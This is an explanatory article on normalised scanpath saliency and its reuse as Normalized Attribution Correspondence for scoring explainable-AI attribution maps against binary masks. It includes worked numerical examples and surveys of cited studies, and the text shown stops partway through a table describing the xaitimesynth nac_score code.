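# Scoring attribution maps against binary masks with normalised scanpath saliency

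## Attribution maps, ground-truth masks and a score from eye-tracking

Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) measures how well a map of predicted visual attention matches the places where people look. It comes from eye-tracking research and dates from 2005. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, who study why machine-learning models produce their outputs, now use the same calculation to compare an attribution map with a binary mask. An attribution map gives each location in an input a number for its contribution to a model's output. A binary mask has ones at the locations that someone has taken as the right answer and zeros elsewhere. The score is high when the large attributions fall inside the mask.

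### What an attribution map is, and why it is hard to check

A location is a pixel if the input is an image, and a time step if it is a series of measurements such as an electrocardiogram. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for the label "bird". An attribution method divides the credit for that score among the pixels, and pixels that counted against the label can get negative values. One common way to do this, which Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, set out formally, is to alter part of the input and see how far the output moves:

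importance of part S = f(x) − f(x with S altered)

Here f is the model and x is the input. If a grey patch over the beak lowers the bird score to 0.3, the beak has an importance of 0.6. Other methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with a tiny change in each pixel, or pass the output backwards through the network's layers.

These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that two explanations rank the features in the same order. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to choices hidden inside the methods. In the beak example, someone had to choose a grey patch to represent "no beak", and a blurred patch might have given a different number.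 They conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, so a disagreement between two maps does not by itself show that either is wrong.

No one can look up the correct map either, because a neural network comes with no record of which pixels decided a case. One way to test an explanation is to change the features with the highest attributions and see whether the model's output changes. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, points out that the results can depend on how the tester changes the features, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that inconsistent explanations can get similar scores on such tests. An independent reference would help, and a binary mask is the simplest kind.

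### Where masks come from

For a time series with N steps, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) defines the mask as a list l₁, …, l_N. An entry is 1 if a feature that distinguishes the classes is present at that step, and 0 if not. For an image the list has one entry per pixel. The fraction of entries equal to 1 is the mask share, p:

p = (l₁ + l₂ + … + l_N) / N

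A box of 60 by 50 pixels in an image of 200 by 150 has a mask share of 3,000/30,000, or 0.1.

With photographs, people usually make the mask by hand. They trace the outline of an object or region, as with the polygon masks in *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019), or draw a box around it, which is quicker but includes some background at the corners. Either mask records where the object is, but the model may have used something else. A classifier could recognise seabirds mostly from the water around them. An accurate attribution map would then have its high values on the water and score badly against an outline of the bird. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on class activation maps (a family of attribution methods for images), gives shortcuts like this as the reason real datasets have no well-defined ground truth. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues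 distinguish the features responsible for the label in the world from the features that influence the model's prediction, which are the ones an explanation has to match.

Synthetic data narrows that gap because the researcher decides what there is to find. Baer builds each time series by adding a feature that occupies only a short window to a background signal, such as random noise, and stores the window as the mask. In one example the series has 100 steps and the window covers 30% of them, so p is 0.3. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* lays circles, squares and triangles over crowded scenes from *Where's Waldo?* The scenes carry no information about the class, and the models reached about 99% accuracy on test images, so the models almost certainly relied on the shapes. However, Baer warns that the generating process may leave an accidental clue, such as a difference in overall signal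 statistics between the classes, which the model may learn instead. A model that tells triangles from circles may also need only one corner, while the mask covers the whole triangle.

Researchers can also make masks from gaze recordings by blurring the recorded points into a heatmap and marking every pixel above some threshold. *Methods for comparing scanpaths and saliency maps* (Le Meur and Baccino, 2012) describes keeping the top 2, 5, 10 or 20% of pixels, which sets the mask share directly. With a fixed threshold value, the mask share would vary from image to image. The heatmap can also combine several people's gaze. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (Wang and Vallejo, 2026) averaged the heatmaps of ten viewers for each of 33 everyday scenes. A gaze mask shows where people looked, so an attribution map that agrees with it resembles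 human attention but may not describe the model correctly.

### Fixations and saliency maps

Human eyes jump from place to place in a scene, and the rests between jumps, which last a few hundred milliseconds, are called fixations. A saliency map predicts where fixations will fall. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) describes it as assigning each location a value that ranks how likely viewers are to fixate it. Classical models compute these values from low-level properties such as brightness, contrast and colour. Many newer models are neural networks that learn from recordings of human gaze.

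To test such a model, researchers show people images, record their fixations and compare these with the map. Wilming, Betz and colleagues (2011) observe in *Measures and Limits of Models of Fixation Selection* that it is not obvious how to make this comparison, because the recordings are not maps. The model predicts a value at every pixel, in arbitrary units, while the data consist of a few points. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) report in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* that each person makes four to six fixations in two seconds of free viewing. The 39 viewers in their dataset therefore give only about 150 to 230 points per image, whereas an image of 1,536 by 1,024 pixels, the size that Wang and Vallejo used, has nearly 1.6 million locations.

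One way out is to blur the fixations into a continuous map and compare two maps, but then the amount of blur can affect the result. It is also possible to leave the points alone and read off the saliency map at each of them. Parkhurst, Law and Niebur did this in 2002 with a measure called chance-adjusted salience:

chance-adjusted salience = mean of the map at the fixated points − mean of the whole map

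A positive score means people looked at places with above-average salience. Without subtraction of the mean, a map with high values everywhere would look like a good prediction.

Chance-adjusted salience is expressed in the units of the map. For example, if a map has two locations with the value 5 and eight with the value 0, its mean is 1. If a viewer fixates once on a 5 and once on a 0, the mean at the fixated points is 2.5, and subtracting the map's mean gives a chance-adjusted salience of 1.5. Multiplying every value in the map by 100 leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the chance-adjusted salience to 150. Wilming and colleagues criticise the measure because the range of a salience map is arbitrary, so the score alone can't show whether a prediction is good.

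### Standardising the map first

Peters, Iyer and colleagues (2005), in *Components of bottom-up gaze allocation in natural images*, removed the defect by putting every map on a common scale before reading values from it. Comparing versions of a model requires such a scale, because an added component can change the range of the map. The 2002 model had computed salience from local detectors, with a coarse form of inhibition across the whole image. Peters and colleagues added components for processes known from the visual cortex. Short-range interactions between units tuned to the orientation of edges reduce clutter, and long-range ones strengthen contours. Another component modelled how processing changes with distance from the centre of gaze. Participants freely viewed natural and artificial images, and the researchers compared their fixations with the map from each version of the model.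 The interactions played a significant part in where people looked, and the different models could explain about half of the observed variance between subjects. Peters and colleagues concluded that attention depends on more than local visual features.

The common scale is the z-score, which is a value minus the mean of its map, divided by the map's standard deviation:

z(x) = (S(x) − μ) / σ

S(x) is the value of the saliency map at location x, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all locations, whether or not anyone fixated them. A z-score of 2 belongs to a location two standard deviations above the map's average. After this step every map has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. NSS is the mean z-score at the M fixated points x₁, …, x_M:

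NSS = [z(x₁) + z(x₂) + … + z(x_M)] / M

The map with ten locations has a standard deviation of 2, so each 5 has a z-score of 2 and each 0 has a z-score of −0.5. The two fixations give an NSS of (2 − 0.5)/2, or 0.75. Multiplying the map by 100 also multiplies its standard deviation by 100, and the score stays at 0.75. The link with the older measure is simple:

NSS = chance-adjusted salience / σ

In the example, this is 1.5/2. The extra division makes the score independent of the map's units, and adding a constant to every value has no effect either. Squaring the values of a positive map keeps them in the same order but generally changes the NSS, whereas a metric based only on ranks would stay the same. To allow for the imprecision of gaze, Le Meur and Baccino use a small neighbourhood around each fixation instead of a single pixel.

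### Reading the number

An NSS of 0, the expected score for points placed at random, means that the fixated points have the same average salience as the whole map. A score of +1 means that their average salience is one standard deviation above the map's average, and a negative score means that it is below the map's average.

A score of 1 is not full marks, as it would be for a proportion or a correlation. Bylinskii and colleagues computed the NSS of several simple predictors over 300 natural images:

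| Predictor | Mean NSS |
|---|---|
| Chance | 0.00 |
| Fixation map from another, randomly chosen image | 0.49 |
| Map that always predicts the centre | 0.92 |
| Fixations of a single observer | 1.65 |
| Estimate for infinitely many observers | 3.29 |

A saliency model that scored 0.9 on those images would be well above chance but no better than guessing that people look at the middle. Le Meur and Baccino illustrate the calculation with a sequence of eight fixations that scores 0.3, which they call a good correspondence. That description looks generous compared with these baselines, though the baselines come from other images.

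Wilming and colleagues credit NSS with having no parameters to set and needing very few fixations. They mainly criticise it for relying on a mean, which lets one extreme value in the map influence the result, though less than it would influence chance-adjusted salience. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) still includes NSS among eight standard saliency metrics.

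### From fixated points to a mask

The NSS formula works with any set of points, whether or not they come from eye-tracking. Bylinskii and colleagues write the fixations as a binary map, with 1 at each fixated pixel and 0 elsewhere, which is a mask covering a very small share of the image. The saliency map can also come from a model that wasn't built to predict saliency. Wang and Vallejo made saliency maps from the predictions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that takes images as input, and compared them with human gaze. The mean NSS was 0.988, so the map values where people looked were, on average, about one standard deviation above the map's mean.

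The version for explanations replaces both. An attribution map takes the place of the saliency map, and the ones of a binary mask take the place of the fixated points:

NAC = (z₁l₁ + z₂l₂ + … + z_N l_N) / (l₁ + l₂ + … + l_N)

Here zᵢ is the z-score of the attribution at location i and lᵢ is the mask's entry there, so the formula gives the mean z-score inside the mask. The name Normalized Attribution Correspondence (NAC) comes from Baer, whose software package includes the score. If the ten values above were attributions and a mask covered the same two locations, the NAC would again be 0.75. A NAC of 0 means that the mean attribution inside the mask equals the mean of the whole map, and a negative NAC means that attributions are lower on average inside the mask than outside it.

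## How the score was carried over to explanations

Researchers replaced the saliency map and the fixations separately, over about seven years. The mean of a standardised map inside a mask is called NMM, AiR-E, NSS or NAC in their papers, so searching for only one of these names misses much of the work. Some researchers scored attribution maps in the strict sense, while others scored activations or attention weights from inside a network, or a model's predictions of human gaze.

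### Fixations inside labelled regions

An early version, from 2019, still used fixations but scored a different kind of map. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* examined what neural networks learn when trained to predict gaze. It used VGG-16, already trained to recognise objects, with one extra layer that turned its features into a saliency map. Each layer contains many units, and each unit produces an activation map, a grid of values that are high where the unit responds. One unit may respond to heads and another to lettering.

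To label the units, the researchers took 700 photographs with the eye movements of 15 people. They grouped the fixations into clusters, drew a polygon around each cluster and assigned it to one of 12 categories, such as "person head", "text" or "vehicle". They then computed

association = NSS(activation map, fixations × polygon mask)

Multiplying by the mask removes the fixations outside the polygon, but the z-scores still come from the whole activation map, and the average still runs over fixated points.

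For each category, the researchers averaged the scores of the ten best activation maps in a layer. Before any training on gaze, one intermediate layer scored 3.46 for human heads, 2.40 for text and 1.27 for ordinary objects, so a network trained to recognise objects already had units that responded where people look. Training on gaze raised the last layer's score for heads from 1.21 to 3.38 when the researchers retrained four layers, but its score for text started at 1.10 and never rose above 1.38. These figures describe the most selective units, because they come from the ten best maps. In a network retrained to recognise scenes, the average of all 512 maps in the last layer scored only 0.12 at human fixations when the network was right about the scene, and 0.11 when it was wrong.

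### Averaging over a drawn region

The same paper contains a test without recorded fixations. It uses 80 search arrays, which are artificial pictures where one item differs from the rest in colour, orientation or some other property. The odd item is easy to see, so the researchers drew a mask around it and took the mean z-score inside. They called the result NMM, for normalised mean value under the annotated mask. The formula is the same as for NAC.

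Two older saliency models, BMS and GBVS, scored 3.65 and 2.57. Three neural networks scored 1.66, 1.25 and 1.19, although two of them, DeepGaze II and SAM, were among the best models on a standard benchmark of photographs, with an NSS of 2.34 each. The researchers also scored the activation maps of their own network before training it on gaze. The ten best maps averaged 2.12 in an intermediate layer but only 0.38 in the last one, so the response to the odd item had largely disappeared by the end of the network. Scores on the same arrays can be compared between models, but DeepGaze II's 1.66 on the arrays and 2.34 on photographs are not on the same scale, because the first averages over a drawn region and the second over fixations.

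In *AiR*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020) brought the calculation closer to explanation by studying models that answer questions about photographs, such as whether there is a bag to the left of the girl in jeans. These models use attention, a set of weights the network computes that set how much each part of an image feeds into the next step. People often read the weights as an explanation of the answer, but they are not attributions, because they show how the network weighted each location at one stage, not what that location contributed to the output.

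Chen and colleagues broke each question into a sequence of operations. For the bag, the steps are to find the jeans, then the girl wearing them, then the bag to her left. There are eight kinds of operation, including *select*, *query* and *compare*. The questions came from GQA, a dataset whose images have annotated objects and relationships, so every step has one or more boxes around the objects that matter. Their score, AiR-E, is the mean z-score of the attention map inside a box, and they described it as inspired by NSS.

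The researchers kept 1,422 questions on 987 images. To exclude trivial questions, they required that the objects relevant to a question together cover at most 4% of the image. Twenty people answered the questions while wearing a headset with an eye-tracker. They read each question, saw the image for three seconds and then answered. On average, 78% of the answers were right.

In this design, the boxes replace the fixations as the standard. Chen and colleagues blurred the fixations into two maps, one from the people who answered a question correctly and one from those who got it wrong. They scored these maps in the same way as the models' attention.

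They compared these with two kinds of machine attention. Spatial attention spreads its weights over a grid of image regions, and object-based attention spreads them over objects a detector has already found. *Attention in Reasoning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the study, gives the scores for every operation. The last column below is the plain average over the eight operations, and each of the two machine rows combines two variants.

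| Map scored | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered correctly | 2.26 (*and*) | 4.17 (*query*) | 3.09 |
| People who answered incorrectly | 1.36 (*or*) | 2.51 (*verify*) | 1.93 |
| Object-based attention | 1.05 (*compare*) | 3.24 (*query*) | 1.83 |
| Spatial attention | −0.17 (*compare*) | 0.73 (*query*) | 0.23 |

On all eight operations, people who answered correctly scored higher than those who answered incorrectly, which is good evidence that the score measures something relevant to the task. Object-based attention scored about the same as the people who answered incorrectly. It scored higher than spatial attention, probably in part because a map made of whole objects fits a box around an object more easily than a coarse grid does.

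A high AiR-E score did not guarantee a right answer. Object-based attention scored best on *query*, where the model has to name a property of an object, such as its colour, but the models did worst on that operation, giving the correct answer an average score of less than 0.3 out of 1. They apparently found the object but failed to recognise the property. For object-based attention, the correlation between AiR-E and success across individual questions reached 0.33 on *query* but was 0.00 on *select*.

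Chen and colleagues also trained models to attend to the right boxes at each step. The score for *compare* rose from 1.38 to 2.55, though the score for *query* fell from 3.65 to 3.34. Accuracy on the GQA test sets rose by 1.0 to 3.8 percentage points across three models. The gain in accuracy is more informative, since a model trained on boxes should score well against them.

### The maximum over several boxes

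Many steps have more than one relevant box. If a question involves chairs and the photograph shows five, attention to any one of them may be enough. For *select*, *filter*, *query*, *verify* and *or*, Chen and colleagues therefore take the highest score among the boxes. For *relate*, *compare* and *and*, which need several groups of objects, they compute a score for each group and average the scores.

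Taking the highest score shifts the chance level. Suppose an attention map has nothing to do with the question, and each box is equally likely to score +0.5 or −0.5, independently of the others. With one box the expected score is 0. With two boxes the maximum is −0.5 only if both are negative, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected score is

0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × (−0.5) = 0.25

With five boxes it is 0.47. The shift is smaller in a real map because the scores for neighbouring boxes are not independent, but it disappears only if all the boxes always have the same score.

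There can be many boxes. Some questions mention an object that isn't in the picture, such as a red bottle on a table that has none. The 2022 paper then uses the 20 objects in the scene that most often occur together with the missing one. Spatial attention scored between 0.10 and 0.17 on *select* and *verify*, which looks slightly better than chance if chance is 0. But taking the maximum over several boxes raises the chance level, so these scores may be no better than chance or even worse. Averaging over all the boxes, or merging them into one mask, would return the chance level to 0 but would penalise a model that attends to only one of the five chairs.

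### Masks made by thresholding another map

A mask can also be made by applying a cut-off to a continuous map. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023), Amorim, Abreu and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers to detect cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue and explained them with eight attribution methods. To get a reference for scoring these explanations, they trained a second kind of neural network, ProtoPNet, which classifies an image by comparing its parts with typical examples and so produces its own map. They turned that map into a mask by keeping its highest values, and used NSS as one of ten metrics borrowed from research on gaze.

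Averaged over the ten metrics, SmoothGrad and occlusion came closest to ProtoPNet's maps, and deconvolution and LIME were usually furthest away. Amorim and colleagues suggest that the resemblance comes from smoothness, which has little to do with accuracy. ProtoPNet's maps are smooth because the network computes them at low resolution and enlarges them, and SmoothGrad and occlusion also give less fine-grained maps. Another difficulty is that ProtoPNet is not the network being explained. The two networks gave the same answer for at least 95% of the patches, but they could have reached it from different pixels.

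More often, the continuous map records human gaze. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, evaluated explanations of vision transformers, networks that split an image into patches and use attention to pass information between them. They made the mask by thresholding a gaze density map. For AUC-Judd, a ranking metric reported alongside NSS, they kept the top 5% of pixels, and they say they made the NSS mask in a similar way.

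Ayyar and colleagues used two datasets, MexCulture and 1,000 images from SALICON. In MexCulture, people looked at 284 photographs of buildings to identify the architectural style, which was also the model's task. SALICON shows everyday scenes with several objects, and its maps are made from mouse movements as a substitute for gaze. Ayyar and colleagues' own methods, RFEM and RFEM-Class, keep only unusually strong attention values.

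| Explanation method | NSS on MexCulture | NSS on SALICON |
|---|---|---|
| RFEM-Class | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| RFEM | 1.01 | 0.21 |
| SAW | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Attention rollout | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| AttnLRP | 0.73 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × relevance | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | −0.04 |

RFEM-Class came first on both, but scores varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 0.72 for RFEM-Class on MexCulture. Ayyar and colleagues think scores are lower on SALICON because its scenes contain several objects. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't easily explain their result for AttnLRP. AttnLRP's maps had an average correlation of 0.67 with the SALICON density maps, so they should be well above their own mean where the density is highest, but their NSS was slightly negative. The mask and the density map may not have marked the same places.

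Wang and Vallejo scaled each viewer's gaze map to run from 0 to 1, averaged the maps, and counted every pixel above a fixed cut-off of 0.1 as fixated. To get a map from each model, they asked it to list 20 to 25 points where people would look, with a weight for each, then drew the points as discs and blurred them. The NSS was 1.13 for Gemini Pro, 1.01 for Gemini Flash, 0.99 for GPT-4o and 0.83 for Claude. Because the maps were not taken from inside the models, these scores measure how well the models can predict gaze when asked and do not evaluate an explanation.

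GPT-4o's score ranged from 0.28 to 1.74 over the 33 images. Wang and Vallejo conclude that the model does better when a scene's risky content is in one well-defined place. The 0.1 cut-off could produce some of that pattern by itself. Few pixels exceed it when all ten viewers look at the same spot, so the mask is small. The mask tends to be larger when their gaze is scattered, and a larger mask lowers the highest score any map can reach. Keeping a fixed percentage of pixels, as Ayyar and colleagues did for AUC-Judd, avoids this problem because the mask then covers the same share of every image.

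Panda, Vilas and colleagues (2024), in *FovEx*, also used gaze as the standard. They explained a vision transformer's classifications and compared the maps with the gaze of people who looked freely at 1,003 photographs. Their method, FovEx, imitates eye movements by blurring the image except around one point and moving that point to where a sharper view helps the classifier. It repeats this several times, then adds up a soft blob around each point to make the map. FovEx's NSS was 14% higher than that of RISE, an older method that also works by altering the image, and 203% higher than Grad-CAM's. These percentages are hard to interpret without the scores, since tripling a score of 0.1 still leaves it close to chance. A map built from blurred points also has a texture like a gaze map's, which may raise its NSS regardless of which parts of the image the classifier used.

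The practice is now common enough that NSS has an entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, under explainability and transparency. The entry describes the score as a comparison between a model's saliency maps and human gaze. The entry is a weak source, because the OECD does not vet entries and this one's references are about other measures, such as the Hellinger distance.

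### Planted windows and the name NAC

In March 2026 Baer applied the score to time series. His package, xaitimesynth, plants features in windows of synthetic data, and he used those windows as the masks. In his example with a window of 30 steps out of 100, the planted feature is a single smooth bump in one class and a burst of oscillation in the other. The window starts at a random step in each series, so an attribution map that always highlights the same steps gains nothing on average.

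NAC is one of eight metrics in the package, and Baer cites Peters and colleagues' 2005 paper as its source. He presents the software without scores for particular attribution methods, so his contribution is the name and a reusable implementation. In xaitimesynth's documentation, *Metrics* lists NSS as another name for NAC and describes it as having no fixed range, while *Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions* adds that reasonable attributions typically score between −3 and +3.

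### How a mask differs from a set of fixations

NSS is calculated the same way for fixations and binary masks, but the two kinds of ground truth differ. Fixations are a sample from a distribution that nobody observes directly, the probability that a person looks at each place in an image. Ten viewers produce a few dozen fixations in the first seconds, and ten other viewers would produce different ones. Even a map that matched the distribution exactly could not be used to predict exactly where the next fixation would land. Its expected NSS is limited by how much people agree, and is high if everyone looks at one face and low if their gaze is scattered. The NSS of 3.29 for infinitely many observers is therefore a useful reference for saliency models, the best of which reached 2.34 in the 2019 comparison.

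A mask labels every pixel, and the labels stay the same when the test is repeated. A map can match the mask perfectly by having one value everywhere inside it and a lower value everywhere outside. A zero in a mask marks a pixel as not part of the answer, whereas a pixel without a fixation may be one that nobody looked at during the recording. If a zero in the mask is wrong, collecting more data of the same kind will not correct it.

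Thresholded gaze falls between the two, because thresholding turns a sample into a labelling and discards how often people looked at each place. Suppose that nine of ten fixations fall on a face, where a map has a z-score of 2, and one falls on a bag, where the z-score is 0. The NSS is (9 × 2 + 1 × 0)/10, or 1.8. Now suppose the cut-off leaves equally large patches around the face and the bag, with the same z-scores throughout. The mean inside the mask is then 1.0, for the same map and the same viewers.

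The locations in a mask are also adjacent, and attributions at neighbouring pixels or time steps tend to be correlated, particularly if the method smooths its output or computes it on a coarse grid. The 30 steps in one of Baer's windows are therefore far from independent, and a score from a box of 3,000 pixels is no more certain than one from a box of 300. Successive fixations aren't fully independent either, but adding viewers adds information. The equivalent for masks is scoring more images or series.

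Some practices from eye-tracking carry over. Standardising over the whole map still makes the score independent of the map's units, and a score of 0 still means that the average value inside the mask equals the average over the whole map. It also still makes sense to score each image before averaging over images, and to report the result alongside other metrics. Le Meur and Baccino's small neighbourhood around each fixation is no longer needed, because a mask already covers an area.

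Agreement between human viewers sets a realistic target for a map that predicts gaze, but not for an attribution map scored against an object's outline. Chen and colleagues had to create a human reference by scoring people's gaze against the same boxes. Wang and Vallejo apply to their thresholded maps the rule of thumb that a score above 1 indicates meaningful alignment. That rule also comes from gaze research, so it needs caution here too.

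The idea that the score has no fixed range causes the most trouble. It is harmless for fixations, because realistic scores are far below the limit. In an image of 1,536 by 1,024 pixels, a map with the value 1 at 200 fixated pixels and 0 everywhere else would have an NSS of about 89. In Baer's example, the window covers 30% of the series. A map with 1 inside the window and 0 outside has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.46, so its NAC is (1 − 0.3)/0.46, or about 1.53. This is the highest possible score on that mask, so a user who expects good attributions to approach +3 would mistake a perfect result for a mediocre one.

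## Preparing the mask and the map, and computing the score

Computing NAC takes a few lines of code, but the map and mask need preparation first, and the choices made in preparing them can change the score considerably. The steps, in order, are to bring the map and mask to the same resolution, deal with negative attributions, combine colour channels, choose the region used to compute the mean and standard deviation, standardise the map, average inside the mask, and average over samples.

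A series of ten time steps with a mask on steps 4 to 6 will serve as the example:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z-score | −0.78 | −0.22 | −0.78 | 1.44 | 2.00 | 0.89 | −0.22 | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.78 |

The attributions add up to 14, so their mean is 1.4. Their squares add up to 52, which gives a variance of 52/10 − 1.4², or 3.24, and a standard deviation of 1.8. The score is the mean of the three z-scores inside the mask:

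NAC = (1.44 + 2.00 + 0.89) / 3 = 1.44

Subtracting the overall mean from the mean inside the mask and dividing once by the standard deviation, (4 − 1.4)/1.8, gives the same result more quickly. No map can score above 1.53 on a mask of this size, so 1.44 is very good.

### Matching the map to the mask

The map and the mask often differ in size. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) compared ten attribution methods on a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes of simple solid shapes. For a question about one object, the mask covers that object's pixels. The scenes measured 320 by 480 pixels but the network took 128 by 128 images, so Arras and colleagues shrank the masks to that size. This makes sense because most of the methods score the pixels the network received. If the preprocessing also crops the image,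 the mask needs the same crop.

Some methods produce a map that is coarser than the network's input. Grad-CAM, for example, computes its map on the small grid of the network's last convolutional layer. Arras and colleagues enlarged it by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new pixels with weighted averages of the nearest old values. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* also resized each activation map to match the input image before scoring it. Shrinking the mask to the coarse grid is the alternative, but it requires a rule for cells that the mask only partly covers.

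Suppose a method averages every two steps of the example, giving the values 0.5, 2, 4, 0.5 and 0. The mask begins at step 4, halfway through the second cell. If a cell counts only when the mask covers more than half of it, the mask contains only the third cell and the NAC is 1.78. If every cell that the mask touches counts, the NAC is 1.09. Most of this difference comes from the size of the mask, since a smaller mask allows higher scores. Assigning each coarse value to both of its steps and keeping the original mask gives 1.32, with no need for a rule about partly covered cells. Giving the half-covered cell a weight of one half in the NAC formula produces the same score. Bilinear interpolation produces a smoother map, but it averages neighbouring values and so changes the standard deviation.

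The score also depends on where the mask's edge lies. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which tested attribution methods on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, used masks that follow the object's pixels because a box gives credit for attribution anywhere inside it. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) added a margin of one image patch around each object's box to include attributions that spill over the edge. A margin cannot lower the object's total if the attributions in the box are summed and none is negative, but it can lower NAC, which is an average. Widening the example's mask by one step on each side adds a 0 and a 1 and lowers the score from 1.44 to 0.67.

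### Signed, positive-only or absolute attributions

A user can keep the signs of the attributions, replace negative values with zero (an operation called ReLU), or drop the signs and keep the sizes. The choice makes no difference to the example as it stands, because it has no negative values. Changing one value shows how far the three options can diverge:

| Attributions | Signed | Positive only | Absolute |
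|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Step 5 changed from 5 to −5 | 0.12 | 1.04 | 1.44 |
| Step 10 changed from 0 to −5 | 1.18 | 1.44 | 1.04 |

In the second row, the largest attribution is still inside the mask, but it now cancels most of the other two. The mean inside the mask falls from 4 to 0.67, close to the overall mean of 0.4, and the standard deviation rises to 2.24. The signed score of 0.12 looks like chance, although the method put nearly all its attribution inside the mask. The same cancellation can occur in real maps wherever a feature has attributions of both signs, as an oscillation might if its peaks count for the class and its troughs count against it.

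Positive-only attributions have the opposite weakness. In the last row, the method gives a strong negative attribution to a step outside the mask, but ReLU removes it, so it doesn't affect the score. If a map has no positive values, ReLU also makes it zero everywhere, and its z-scores are undefined.

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* offers some evidence for ReLU. The study used attributions that add up to the similarity between a piece of language and an image, with negative values where the two clearly clash. It treats negative attributions as generally unreliable and reports that ReLU worked better than normalisations that kept them. However, the study aimed to predict where people look, and people may simply look at what matches the words, in which case the mismatches would add little. An explanation of a classifier may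 also need to show evidence against the class.

Whether to use signed or absolute values depends on the attribution method and the question. Signed values test whether the mask contains evidence for the class, while absolute values test whether it contains whatever moved the output in either direction. Absolute values suit plain gradients, because a gradient's sign shows whether making a pixel brighter would raise or lower the output. A negative gradient on a bird's beak does not mean that the beak counts against "bird". For methods whose values add up to the output, computing both scores is useful. A signed score near 0 with a high absolute score suggests that positive and negative values cancel inside the mask, whereas two low scores suggest that the method is highlighting something else.

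Grad-CAM applies ReLU as part of its own calculation, so comparing it with another method's signed map is consistent only if that map also goes through ReLU. A map's signs also depend on which output the method explains. Arras and colleagues always explained the network's answer. In a two-class model, explaining the other class can reverse every sign, which would turn the example's 1.44 into −1.44.

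### Combining colour channels

A colour image has three values at each pixel, and most attribution methods return an attribution for each. The mask has only one value per pixel, so the three attributions have to be combined into one. Take a pixel with attributions of 2 for red, −3 for green and 1 for blue. Their sum is 0, the largest absolute value is 3 and the sum of squares is 14. Applying ReLU first and then summing gives 3. The pixel can therefore look irrelevant or important depending on the rule. How to treat signs has to be decided before how to combine channels, because summing may cancel positive and negative attributions.

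Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to combine a pixel's channel attributions into one value, so they tried ten rules, four of which apply ReLU first. They scored the resulting maps with relevance mass accuracy, the share of the total attribution that lies inside the mask, and relevance rank accuracy, the share of the K highest attributions that lie inside a mask of K pixels. Sums of squares, with or without ReLU, worked best for mass accuracy. The largest absolute value worked best for rank accuracy, whichever attribution method they used.

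Squaring probably helps mass accuracy because it gives the strongest attributions a larger share of the total, but there is no reason to expect it to help NAC. Squaring the attributions in the ten-step example lowers the NAC slightly, from 1.44 to 1.38, because it makes the values inside the mask less equal. For signed maps, the plain sum is the natural choice because it keeps the total attribution unchanged. For absolute maps, either the sum of absolute values or the largest absolute value is reasonable, provided every method in the comparison uses the same rule.

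Arras and colleagues let each method use whichever rule and settings scored highest for it. This is a fair way to measure a method's best performance, but a user with a new image and no mask couldn't tune it that way. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, would have scored at least 0.10 lower in mass accuracy with the settings its inventors suggested. *Playing the Network Backward* used a better procedure, choosing the settings for every method on 50 images and then scoring the chosen versions once on 565 others.

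### The region for the mean and standard deviation

Normalisation usually covers the whole map, as with NSS, but part of the map may be padding rather than real input. Software often pads short series with zeros to make them all equally long, or adds black borders to make an image square. Attributions there are often zero, which lowers the mean and generally raises the score. Adding ten padded steps with zero attribution to the example increases the NAC from 1.44 to 2.27, even though the explanation hasn't changed. It is safer to leave padding out of the calculation, after checking that the method gave it little attribution.

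Taking the mean and standard deviation only from locations outside the mask would produce a different metric. In the example, those seven values have a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so the result would be 8.2. Using one mean and standard deviation for the whole dataset is also a poor choice, because samples with large attributions would dominate the average.

The calculation should start from the raw attributions, not from an image made for display. Plotting software may cut off extreme values so that one bright pixel doesn't hide the rest, and this changes the score. Rescaling the values from 0 to 1, which xaitimesynth recommends for its error metrics, doesn't change NAC.

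### What nac_score does, line by line

xaitimesynth's function `nac_score` handles the last three steps. It takes the attributions and the dataset with its masks, then works through every channel of every sample separately. For a single pair of sample and channel, the code runs as follows:

| Code | What it does | Ten-step example |
|---|---|---|
| `a, m = attr[i, :, j], masks[i, :, j]` | Takes the attributions and the mask for sample i and channel j | Ten values, three of them in the mask |
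| `region = m if ground_truth_only else ~m` | Selects the locations inside the mask, or those outside it if the user asks | Steps 4 to 6 |
| `if not np.any(region)` | Gives a score of 0 if no location is selected | Does not apply |
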